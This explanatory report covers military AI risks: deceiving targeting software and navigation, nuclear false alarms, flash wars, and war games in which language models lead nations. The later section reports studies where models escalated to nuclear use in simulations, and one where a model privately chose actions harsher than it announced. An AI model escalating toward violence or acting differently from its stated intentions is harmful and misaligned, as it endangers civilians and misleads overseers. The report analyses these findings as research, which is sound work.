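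Hiding a target can also endanger whatever is next to it. Suppose a drone's software scores objects by how likely they are to be targets, and gives a military truck 0.9 and a nearby bus 0.5. A pattern on the truck then lowers its score to 0.4. If the drone attacks whichever object scores highest, it now attacks the bus. If it attacks only objects that score above 0.7, it attacks neither. Developers can therefore prevent this kind of wrong attack by setting a minimum score, even if they cannot prevent the deception.

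### Tyres on bombers and dummy launchers

Satellite images from August 2023 show car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Russian bomber at Engels air base. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's technology chief, gave the tyres as an example of deceiving machine vision, saying that with tyres on top, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (SlashGear, *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*). The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) presents this as the tactic's likely aim, but Russia has not explained the tyres.

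The missiles concerned may not use learned recognition. According to The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, the tyres may break up an aircraft's infrared outline and so confuse cruise missiles that match a target to a stored image. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* also relays the view that heat matters more than shape. Russia's use of tyres shows that it thought missile seekers worth deceiving, but not that adversarial examples work in combat. There appear to be no public figures on how many missiles missed because of the tyres.

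Decoys work in the opposite way, by drawing fire. Oleniak reports that Russia also painted images of aircraft and put tyres on them. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had attracted at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A decoy makes a weapon attack the wrong object, but the side that places it normally chooses a spot where a strike will do no harm. It endangers civilians if it stands near their homes, or if someone uses it to get the enemy blamed for hitting them.

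### Warships that had never left port

Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions, and websites show these positions on public maps. On 18 June 2021 the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen* arrived in Odesa. That night, AIS tracks showed them leaving port and approaching to within two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian fleet's base in Crimea, according to The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?*. Both ships were actually 180 miles away. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory notes that a live webcam showed *Defender* in port.

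Other false tracks appeared that year. SkyTruth's *Systematic data analysis reveals false vessel tracks* (2021) describes how the Swedish Navy confirmed that the reported positions of nine of its vessels on 4 and 5 February were false. Another track showed an American destroyer off Crimea when it had not left port. False tracks may have affected more than 100 warships from as many as 14 countries.

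Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Suspicion fell on Russia, although two Russian warships also had apparently false tracks into Ukrainian and Polish waters, according to a BBC report reposted in meericksmith's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* (2021). A Danish naval analyst told Euronews (2021) that he read the *Defender* track as a warning to the crews. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* suggests the motive was either mischief or an attempt to build up supposed evidence of hostile intent. Five days after the false track appeared, *Defender* actually sailed near Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots, which Britain denied.

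There is no public evidence that the false tracks deceived a naval crew. Bjorn Bergman, who analysed the data, explained that somebody can insert an invented track into the data from a shore receiver, so nearby ships might never receive it. But some military software, such as MetaConstellation, also takes in ship-tracking signals, so a false track could reach a commander's map and look more reliable there than on a public website.

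### False satellite signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are weak when they reach the ground, so a stronger false signal can replace them. If a false signal tells a drone that it is two kilometres east of its true position, the autopilot steers west to compensate, and the drone arrives two kilometres west of its target.

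RUSI says Iran's Revolutionary Guard habitually uses such spoofing near the Strait of Hormuz. Ukraine has also used false signals to divert Russian attack drones. A diverted drone usually misses its target, but it still comes down somewhere with its explosives.

It can also be hard to tell whether a drone strayed into a country or was sent there on purpose. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Three governments gave accounts of the incident, and each had reasons to prefer its own. Belarus said that electronic warfare had thrown drones off course, Poland called the incursion deliberate, and Russia denied planning to hit targets in Poland.

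Spoofing is more dangerous if the drone chooses its own target. Its operators may have limited it to a stretch of road where they expect only military vehicles. If spoofing sends it two kilometres off course, it might search a village and attack whatever looks most like a truck. The software would have followed its instructions, but the operators' choice of search area would no longer protect anyone. Drones that can navigate without satellite signals, as the V-BAT did in its 2024 test, are less exposed to spoofing.

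### How a third party might provoke a war

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have warships in the same narrow sea during a crisis, and a third party would benefit from a war between them. The third party creates a false track that shows one of A's frigates entering B's waters at night. It also imitates the radio emissions of a frigate preparing to fire. B's software combines the two signals and marks the false frigate as a probable attacker. One of B's crews then fires at the nearest real frigate, 20 kilometres away, and A's ships fire back.

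For this to happen, all of these checks would have to fail:

1. B's staff know that people can fake ship tracks, but accept this one as evidence.
2. B's radar operators do not notice that the reported position is empty.
3. No aircraft, drone, satellite or patrol boat inspects the position, or the pictures arrive too late.
4. The software treats two signals from one deceiver as independent reports.
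5. B's crew does not call the frigate by radio, or does not believe its answer.
6. B's commander decides that waiting is more dangerous than firing.
7. Nobody notices that the real frigate is 20 kilometres from the supposed attacker in time to stop the missile.
8. A's commander takes the attack for a deliberate decision by B's government and fires back instead of only defending the ship.
9. The two governments do not speak in time, or do not believe each other.

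If each check failed one time in five, independently of the others, all nine would fail together about once in two million attempts. But a crisis makes several failures likely at once, because frightened people in a hurry ask fewer questions and may all be looking at the same false map. If five of the checks were certain to fail, the chance would rise to one in 625. These numbers are invented, but the difference between them is the main reason not to dismiss the scenario. Automated defences could raise the risk further by removing the radio call and the commander's decision.

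There appears to be no publicly documented case in which a third party used false signals to make two rivals fire on each other. Nobody fired at the ships that falsely appeared off Crimea in 2021. In the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, American destroyers reported an attack that almost certainly never happened, and the United States bombed North Vietnam the next day, but the sailors had misread their own instruments and no third party had planted the signals. The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because a successful deception could leave each side convinced that the other had started the fighting.

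## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and AI in nuclear early warning

Early warning systems are the sensors and procedures that detect an incoming attack and report it to decision-makers. They can report an attack that is not happening even if no enemy has deceived them, and both superpowers' systems falsely reported nuclear attacks during the Cold War. A nuclear launch in response to a false alarm could kill more people than any targeting error could.

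### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes it had reported five. In The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), Petrov recalled deciding that the alarm was false less than five minutes after it began.

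Stanislav Petrov had been taught that an American attack would be massive, and he could not see why anyone would start a war with five missiles. He also considered the satellite system "raw" because the military had rushed it into service. According to Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), operators could check the computer's alert against the satellite's picture, which did not show a launch.

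Ground radars showed nothing either, but this was weak evidence. They could not see beyond the horizon, so they would have detected missiles only about 15 minutes before impact, in a flight of about 30 minutes. In the first five minutes, their screens would have been empty even during a real attack. Petrov later said he was "only 50/50" (Los Angeles Times, *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, 2015).

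Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most reflected light. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds over Malmstrom could then have reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and the computer may have counted another launch each time a different cloud did so. The researchers call the cloud explanation a guess, but a Soviet commission reportedly also found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same fields from a second angle, because sunlight is unlikely to cause a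 false alarm from both angles at once.

### How close it came to a launch

In the best-known version of the story, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by breaking the rules. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) reports that Soviet protocol was to retaliate and that he decided not to tell his superiors about the launches.

Podvig disputes both points. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, and Petrov told the next command centre that it was false. At least three levels of command stood above him, ending with the General Staff. The General Staff and the political leaders could at most have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch order technically possible but did not launch any missiles. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely".

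Other Soviet incidents support him. In January 1978, an officer showing a radar station to a senior party official ran the live computer in training mode without warning his superiors. It reported a Chinese missile attack to every command centre up to the General Staff. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the retaliation procedure. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty missile-force command centres, and only one division obeyed.

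The argument that the danger was greater rests mainly on Soviet leaders' state of mind. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and later an expert on nuclear command, thought they would have retaliated if told of an attack with only a couple of minutes to decide. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, reportedly feared a surprise attack. Podvig acknowledges that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, and that the evidence comes mostly from memoirs and interviews. Even so, a launch would have required several people to abandon a procedure designed to make them wait, so his account is better supported. He also gives Petrov full credit. In an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he notes that the satellites' designers were proud of leaving the assessment to computers, so it took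 courage to insist that the computer was wrong.

The Soviet practice of waiting before retaliating may not be a safeguard today. The United States keeps the option of launching before enemy warheads land. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has also allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a missile launch, although Podvig suspects that Russia still largely follows the older practice.

### American false alarms

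The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that on 9 November 1979 a technician loaded a tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Raw satellite data showed no launches.

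On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip caused a different kind of false alarm. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip randomly turned some zeros into twos. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Kimball (2019) writes that an assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of 2,200 missiles, a number consistent with the fault. Three days later the error recurred while NORAD was trying to find the source, and the crews started their engines again.

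Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war.

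In the US warning system, an alarm went through several stages of review before a decision. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats. Only four cases went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. None reached the final stage, which brings in the president.

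### How much an alarm proves

Hart and Goldwater heard from NORAD that faulty equipment might send false warning data two or three times a year. Suppose that false alarms come three times a year and that the chance of a real nuclear attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. If the system never misses an attack, the probability that an alarm is real is

real attacks ÷ (real attacks + false alarms) = 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 3)

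or about 1 in 30,000. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, the denominator would fall to 0.0101. An alarm would then be real about once in 100 times and false the other 99.

This would be a 300-fold improvement, but crews would probably trust the system far more than it deserved. An officer who served for 20 years under the old system would see about 60 false alarms. Under the new one, the officer would have an 82% chance of seeing none, and would have little reason to expect the first alarm to be false. The automation bias experiments described earlier suggest that people who know little about a system's limits are especially likely to trust it. Podvig lists the operators' low opinion of the Soviet warning system among the things that reduced the danger.

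The probability also depends on political conditions. The 1-in-10,000 figure is an average, and the risk would be much higher in some weeks than in others. The table compares an ordinary period with a severe crisis in which the chance of an attack in a given week is 1 in 100, an invented figure.

| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real, ordinary period | Chance that an alarm is real, crisis week |
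|---|---|---|
| Three a year | 1 in 30,000 | About 15% |
| One a century | About 1% | About 98% |

A more accurate warning system is most useful in a crisis, but only if its error rate stays low when forces on both sides are moving and behaving unusually. Someone also has to judge whether the country is in a crisis, because the system cannot determine that from a satellite image of a missile field. Petrov made this judgement when he doubted that an attack would come without warning.

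### What AI could improve and worsen

The software that failed in 1983 followed human-written rules. A model trained on recordings of clouds, sunlight and rocket exhaust might have recognised the reflection. Forden and colleagues note that Russia sends nearly all its raw satellite data to the ground, which gives it a detailed record of natural backgrounds. Software could also compare sources quickly and detect that no sensor supported a reported attack, as the officers did in 1980.

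Some failures need simpler remedies than AI. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the operators. An ordinary program that matched radar tracks with announced launches could have resolved the alarm.

Good early warning can also calm leaders. Forden and colleagues argue that American early-warning satellites have been most important for showing that nobody had launched missiles. Paul Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI might also make it harder for a country to secretly gather forces for a surprise attack.

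But Scharre pointed out that nobody has training data for a surprise nuclear attack. Developers would have to use simulations, and a simulation tape caused the 1979 alarm. A model trained on similar material might have been more certain than the officers that the attack was real. A model trained on real backgrounds could also fail on a rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite missing from its data.

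Scharre cited VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s that was supposed to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. KGB officers had an incentive to send in reports, so they supplied bogus ones. Invented reports would also distort a learning model's estimates, and the model might put the chance of an attack at, say, 70% without a reliable explanation.

Combining all the data into one picture could hide discrepancies that help people spot errors. In June 1980, the command posts' displays showed conflicting information, which helped officers to recognise the error. If all the posts had relied on the same AI system, their displays might have shown the same false attack. Keeping some sensors and software separate would preserve this check, but the picture would be slower to produce and less tidy.

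Accurate AI could be dangerous too. Garcia warns that it could weaken a state's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Soviet planners could wait before launching partly because they expected some weapons to survive. A document Podvig cites suggests that about 15% of mobile missile launchers would remain and could destroy 80 American targets. If AI helped an enemy find more launchers and only 3% survived, they could destroy about 16 targets, and waiting would look much riskier. Leaders might then plan to launch on warning, which would make every false alarm more dangerous, even if the AI never caused one.

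### How a flash war could start

The usual model for a flash war, in which automated forces escalate before anyone can intervene, is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. American share prices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then largely recovered. According to the regulators' joint report, a program selling a large number of futures contracts adjusted its speed to trading volume. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which increased the volume, so the first program sold faster while other buyers withdrew. The crash was an unintended result of programs that were each following their instructions.

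The military equivalent might develop like this:

1. During a crisis at sea, one side's software misreads a drone's turn as an attack and jams it.
2. The other side's software classifies the jamming as preparation for a strike and sends more drones.
3. The first side's automated defences detect the larger force and shoot down several drones.
4. The other side's software fires at the ship that shot them down.
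5. Commanders on both sides receive reports of an enemy attack, without a clear record of what their own systems did first, and they approve further strikes.

If each reaction takes five seconds, the two sides could exchange 36 moves in the three minutes an officer needs to read the first report and call a superior. Whether the fighting escalates depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is 1.5 times as strong as the last, the tenth is nearly 58 times as strong as the original act, but if every response is 0.8 times as strong, the tenth is about a tenth as strong as the original. One side's restraint may not be enough, because if one side responds with 0.8 times the force of the last move and the other with 1.5 times, the force still grows by a fifth each round.

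In the 2010 flash crash, an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* points out that such circuit breakers work because an exchange controls all the traders, whereas nobody controls both sides in a battle. It proposes a treaty requiring AI systems to scale back attacks when fighting intensifies too quickly. But an attacker would have reason to disable the mechanism or take what it wanted before the fighting reached the threshold. Exchanges also reversed some of the damage by cancelling thousands of the most extreme trades, which is not possible after a missile strike.

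Military command has pauses that high-speed trading lacks. Trading programs have standing permission to buy and sell, while most weapons need someone's authority to fire, and ships and aircraft take time to move. The American warning conferences and the Soviet preliminary command put several people and decisions between an alarm and a nuclear launch. A flash war is therefore more plausible among air defences, drones or cyber weapons than between nuclear arsenals, though it could still lead to nuclear use if leaders mistook the sudden losses for the start of a larger attack. No flash war has been publicly confirmed.

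### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, had no means of verification and did not include Russia. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to help people decide faster while keeping the AI under human authority. Researchers have found that language models sometimes choose to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but no nuclear-armed state has announced plans to let a model make that decision.

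These commitments leave open how much AI may shape the information that leaders receive. American policy from 2022 also requires human involvement in actions critical to "informing" the president's decision, not only in carrying it out, but it might still allow software to classify every signal while an officer approved the result. Petrov's decision was valuable because he had grounds to question the computer's output, which a person who saw only a summary might lack.

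Dennis Phua, in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), an analysis from a Singapore institute, is concerned with what governments do before they consider firing. Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an enemy intends, so faster warnings may lead them to raise readiness or move forces too soon. The other side may then see those precautions as preparations for war. Phua proposes four questions before anyone acts on an AI-enabled warning:

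- Can others see the response?
- Can the government reverse it?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow later options before leaders understand what is happening?

The June 1980 alarm shows why these questions matter even when people correctly reject a warning. The US Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the response already in progress included its departure. The Soviet Union could have misread the flight, especially if tensions had been higher. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous, but some checks take very little time. After the alarm, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before sending bomber crews to their aircraft.

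## Simulated crises with human and language-model players

Researchers can't stage a real nuclear crisis to see how AI would affect it, so they use war games, in which players act as governments or commanders and decide what to do as an imagined crisis unfolds. The players used to be people, but researchers now also use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one set of games, models turned to nuclear weapons almost every time, but in another experiment, one of the same models almost never chose to escalate.

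### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game run by the American research institute RAND. The game simulated a crisis in East Asia in which the main powers had large numbers of autonomous weapons. Players switched their forces to a more autonomous setting to signal commitment, and the speed of these systems then led to escalation that nobody had intended. This is close to the mechanism behind a flash war, but a single game can show only that people might start one by accident, not how often they would.

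In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg compared how teams responded in simulated crises after an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The players were security professionals, many of them military officers. In otherwise identical crises, teams that lost a drone responded less forcefully. This is consistent with what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump said he had called off a strike because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate.

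Replacing crews with machines can therefore make some incidents easier to contain, but not those in which a machine kills people. Lin-Greenberg also argues that states will send drones on missions they would consider too dangerous for a crew, which creates more incidents.

Jacquelyn Schneider directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Between 2018 and 2020, she and her colleagues ran a crisis game with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each team led a country on the brink of nuclear war. The researchers varied whether a team could use a cyberattack against the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Fear of being hacked did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first, but it did encourage some to delegate or automate launch authority.

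Teams that had the cyber weapon were more dangerous, because they trusted it too much and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces. The game's instructions described the weapon's effects as uncertain in scope and duration. Schneider writes in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that players "wished away the uncertainty" in the hope of escaping a situation with no good way out. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to do so. The weapon was not AI, but a leader with software that was advertised as able to find every enemy missile launcher would be similarly tempted to trust it and attack.

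People in these games know that nobody will die, so they may take more risks than real leaders would. They may also act more carefully because colleagues are watching. The comparisons between teams are more reliable than the absolute rates, since every team played under the same artificial conditions.

### The first games between language models

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early games, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, eight copies of one model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing daily from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each scenario.

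All five models escalated, often suddenly and without a predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. The worst model was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained with human feedback, which rewards a model for giving answers people prefer. All five models are now long out of date, and the study matters today mainly because others have reused its design. For instance, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 paper, adapts it to measure legal risk and moral harm in more realistic conflicts.

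Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used the design to test whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. They chose a small model, Mistral-7B, whose developers had done little to make it avoid harmful answers, and ran only the peaceful starting scenario. One measure lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The others added fewer than 50 words to an instruction of about 1,800 words.

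| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Under 1 point lower | 8% |
| Model first writes how to balance its aims against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times in ten unmodified games. Tension still rose during the games, but the score on the last day was about 40% lower with either this instruction or the lowest temperature.

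Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model in one scenario is weak evidence for this, as they partly acknowledge, although a poorly trained model was a sensible hard test. The score doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered to every threat would score very well. If 50 words can halve escalation, 50 careless or aggressive words might increase it just as easily.

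### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the fullest study of this kind. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more warheads, 1,944 to 347, and State Beta had a much larger army. In the instructions, Alpha's president was young, cautious and anxious not to look weak, and Beta's premier was experienced and prone to dramatic gestures.

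In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman Kahn. They saw a description of each action but not its score.

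| Part of the ladder | Number of actions | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw 50 km behind the border |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Recall an ambassador; launch a full-scale assault |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration; strike one military target |
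| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Strike a base in the enemy's homeland; threaten its cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of five points ended the game. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. Six of them ended well before the deadline.

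In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with battlefield weapons. In 16 games, a side went at least as far as threatening the enemy's cities. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither copy went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

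| Model | Games in which it reached tactical use or higher | Threatened cities or went further | Strategic war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at or above the nuclear threshold. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applies that 25% to cases where an enemy had used nuclear weapons, but the figure also covers mere announcements. Payne gives a rate of 18% after tactical nuclear use or higher.

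### How the models explained their choices

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it rarely reached tactical nuclear use (17%) and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use every time. In a contest over mineral deposits that ended at turn 15, GPT-5.2 wrote on the final turn that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. It ordered a limited strike and won.

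When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. When the stakes were higher, it usually went further than it had announced. In 10 of the 14 player slots it filled in the tournament, it escalated as far as threatening cities but no further. In one turn, it wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and still threatened cities.

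Gemini 3 Flash treated unpredictability as a tool and was the only model to deliberately choose strategic nuclear war. It did so on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions said the enemy was about to strike. Claude received the same warning in another game and questioned it, noting that the intelligence was uncertain and that acting on it could cause the war Claude wanted to prevent. Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions and eventually won.

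The models also predicted each other fairly well until a deadline approached. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, so Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes. Past restraint can mislead human leaders in a similar way.

These explanations are useful, but the models wrote them before choosing, and they may not describe what determined the choice. Payne notes that in the open-ended games GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its own position as weak and then did nothing about it.

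### The dispute over Payne's results

The accident rule is the easiest part of the study to criticise. Payne added it to represent the miscommunication and technical failure of real crises. Whenever a model chose an action at or above the nuclear threshold, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. At 10% per move, a side that makes ten such moves has a 65% chance of at least one accident.

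A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the 21 games had 46 accidents, which could only escalate the crisis. Accidents caused two of the three strategic wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. The post is right that the results count these attacks as GPT-5.2's behaviour, although Payne says clearly in several places that they were accidents.

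The accident also undermines Payne's interpretation that GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it to surprise Gemini with a strategic attack. On that last turn, GPT-5.2 chose the nuclear campaign it had announced, and the accident turned it into a strategic attack.

Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* described at least one tactical detonation in each of the 20 games, but Payne's category covers every action scored 450 or more, including two that only threaten cities. The 95% figure probably overstates nuclear use only slightly, because Payne reports just three cases in which a side threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

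Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more habitual than counting by decision. According to the forum post, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or higher in at most 11% of its actions. An average game had about 31 decisions, two per turn. If each had an independent 11% chance of reaching that level, about 97% of games would include at least one such decision. The per-game figure is more relevant to a government, since a single use would be a disaster.

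The scoring also rewarded escalation, which is a deeper problem. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not lower a side's score. The rules treated strategic war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so one side could destroy the other's cities and win. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not face those rules. GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games would have looked sensible under a scoring system that made nuclear war a defeat for everyone.

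Payne answers a related criticism, that the Cold War setting primed the models. He points out that each model played both countries and kept its distinctive style, and that identical instructions produced very different behaviour. This is good evidence of real differences between models, but it does not show that they would use nuclear weapons so often under other rules. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the story that came with it. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the findings had not been peer-reviewed.

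### Single questions instead of games

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, tests models on one recommendation at a time. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, from CSIS and the American company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

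In the escalation scenarios, models chose among five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Random choice would have produced one of these two options 40% of the time.

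All five runs agreed on just 43% of escalation questions, though the runs differed only in the order of the options. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, that share was 42%. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often.

Which country a model advised had a larger effect than added pressure on how often it chose a nuclear option. Models chose one in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since some answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

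An earlier benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, as Elbaum and Panter summarise it, found models most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain. Its options were different, and its scenarios covered intervention and alliances as well as crises. The contrast is a reason not to call models biased for or against a country in general.

The top option almost vanished in Payne (2025), *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*. Payne was testing an idea from psychology, that people take more risks when they think they are losing. He gave five models a disputed sea area, border or trade route and three choices:

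- Negotiate, and be certain of gaining half a point.
- Match the opponent's move, with a 50% chance of gaining one point.
- Escalate, with a 25% chance of gaining two points.

Each option was worth half a point on average, but the models took more risks when the text described a loss. In the border dispute, for example, they matched the opponent's move in 75% of cases when they were losing ground and 32% when they stood to gain. They chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions across the three English scenarios, but 12 times in about 245 in a French version of the border dispute.

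Payne thinks the language of diplomacy prompted the models to act like responsible statesmen. A simpler explanation is that the models avoided escalation because it offered no extra reward on average and had a 75% chance of failure. But the odds can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same odds in a story about a sports final chose the riskiest play in 86% of cases when their team was behind.

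### Comparison with national-security experts

Most of these studies have no human players, so they cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than the officials they might advise. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had OpenAI models simulate the teams' decisions.

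The people and the models broadly agreed on the approach but differed on particular actions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the central finding, that model responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. Payne's summary, that the models were significantly more aggressive, is somewhat stronger. The game offered no nuclear options, so its results are not evidence about nuclear decisions.

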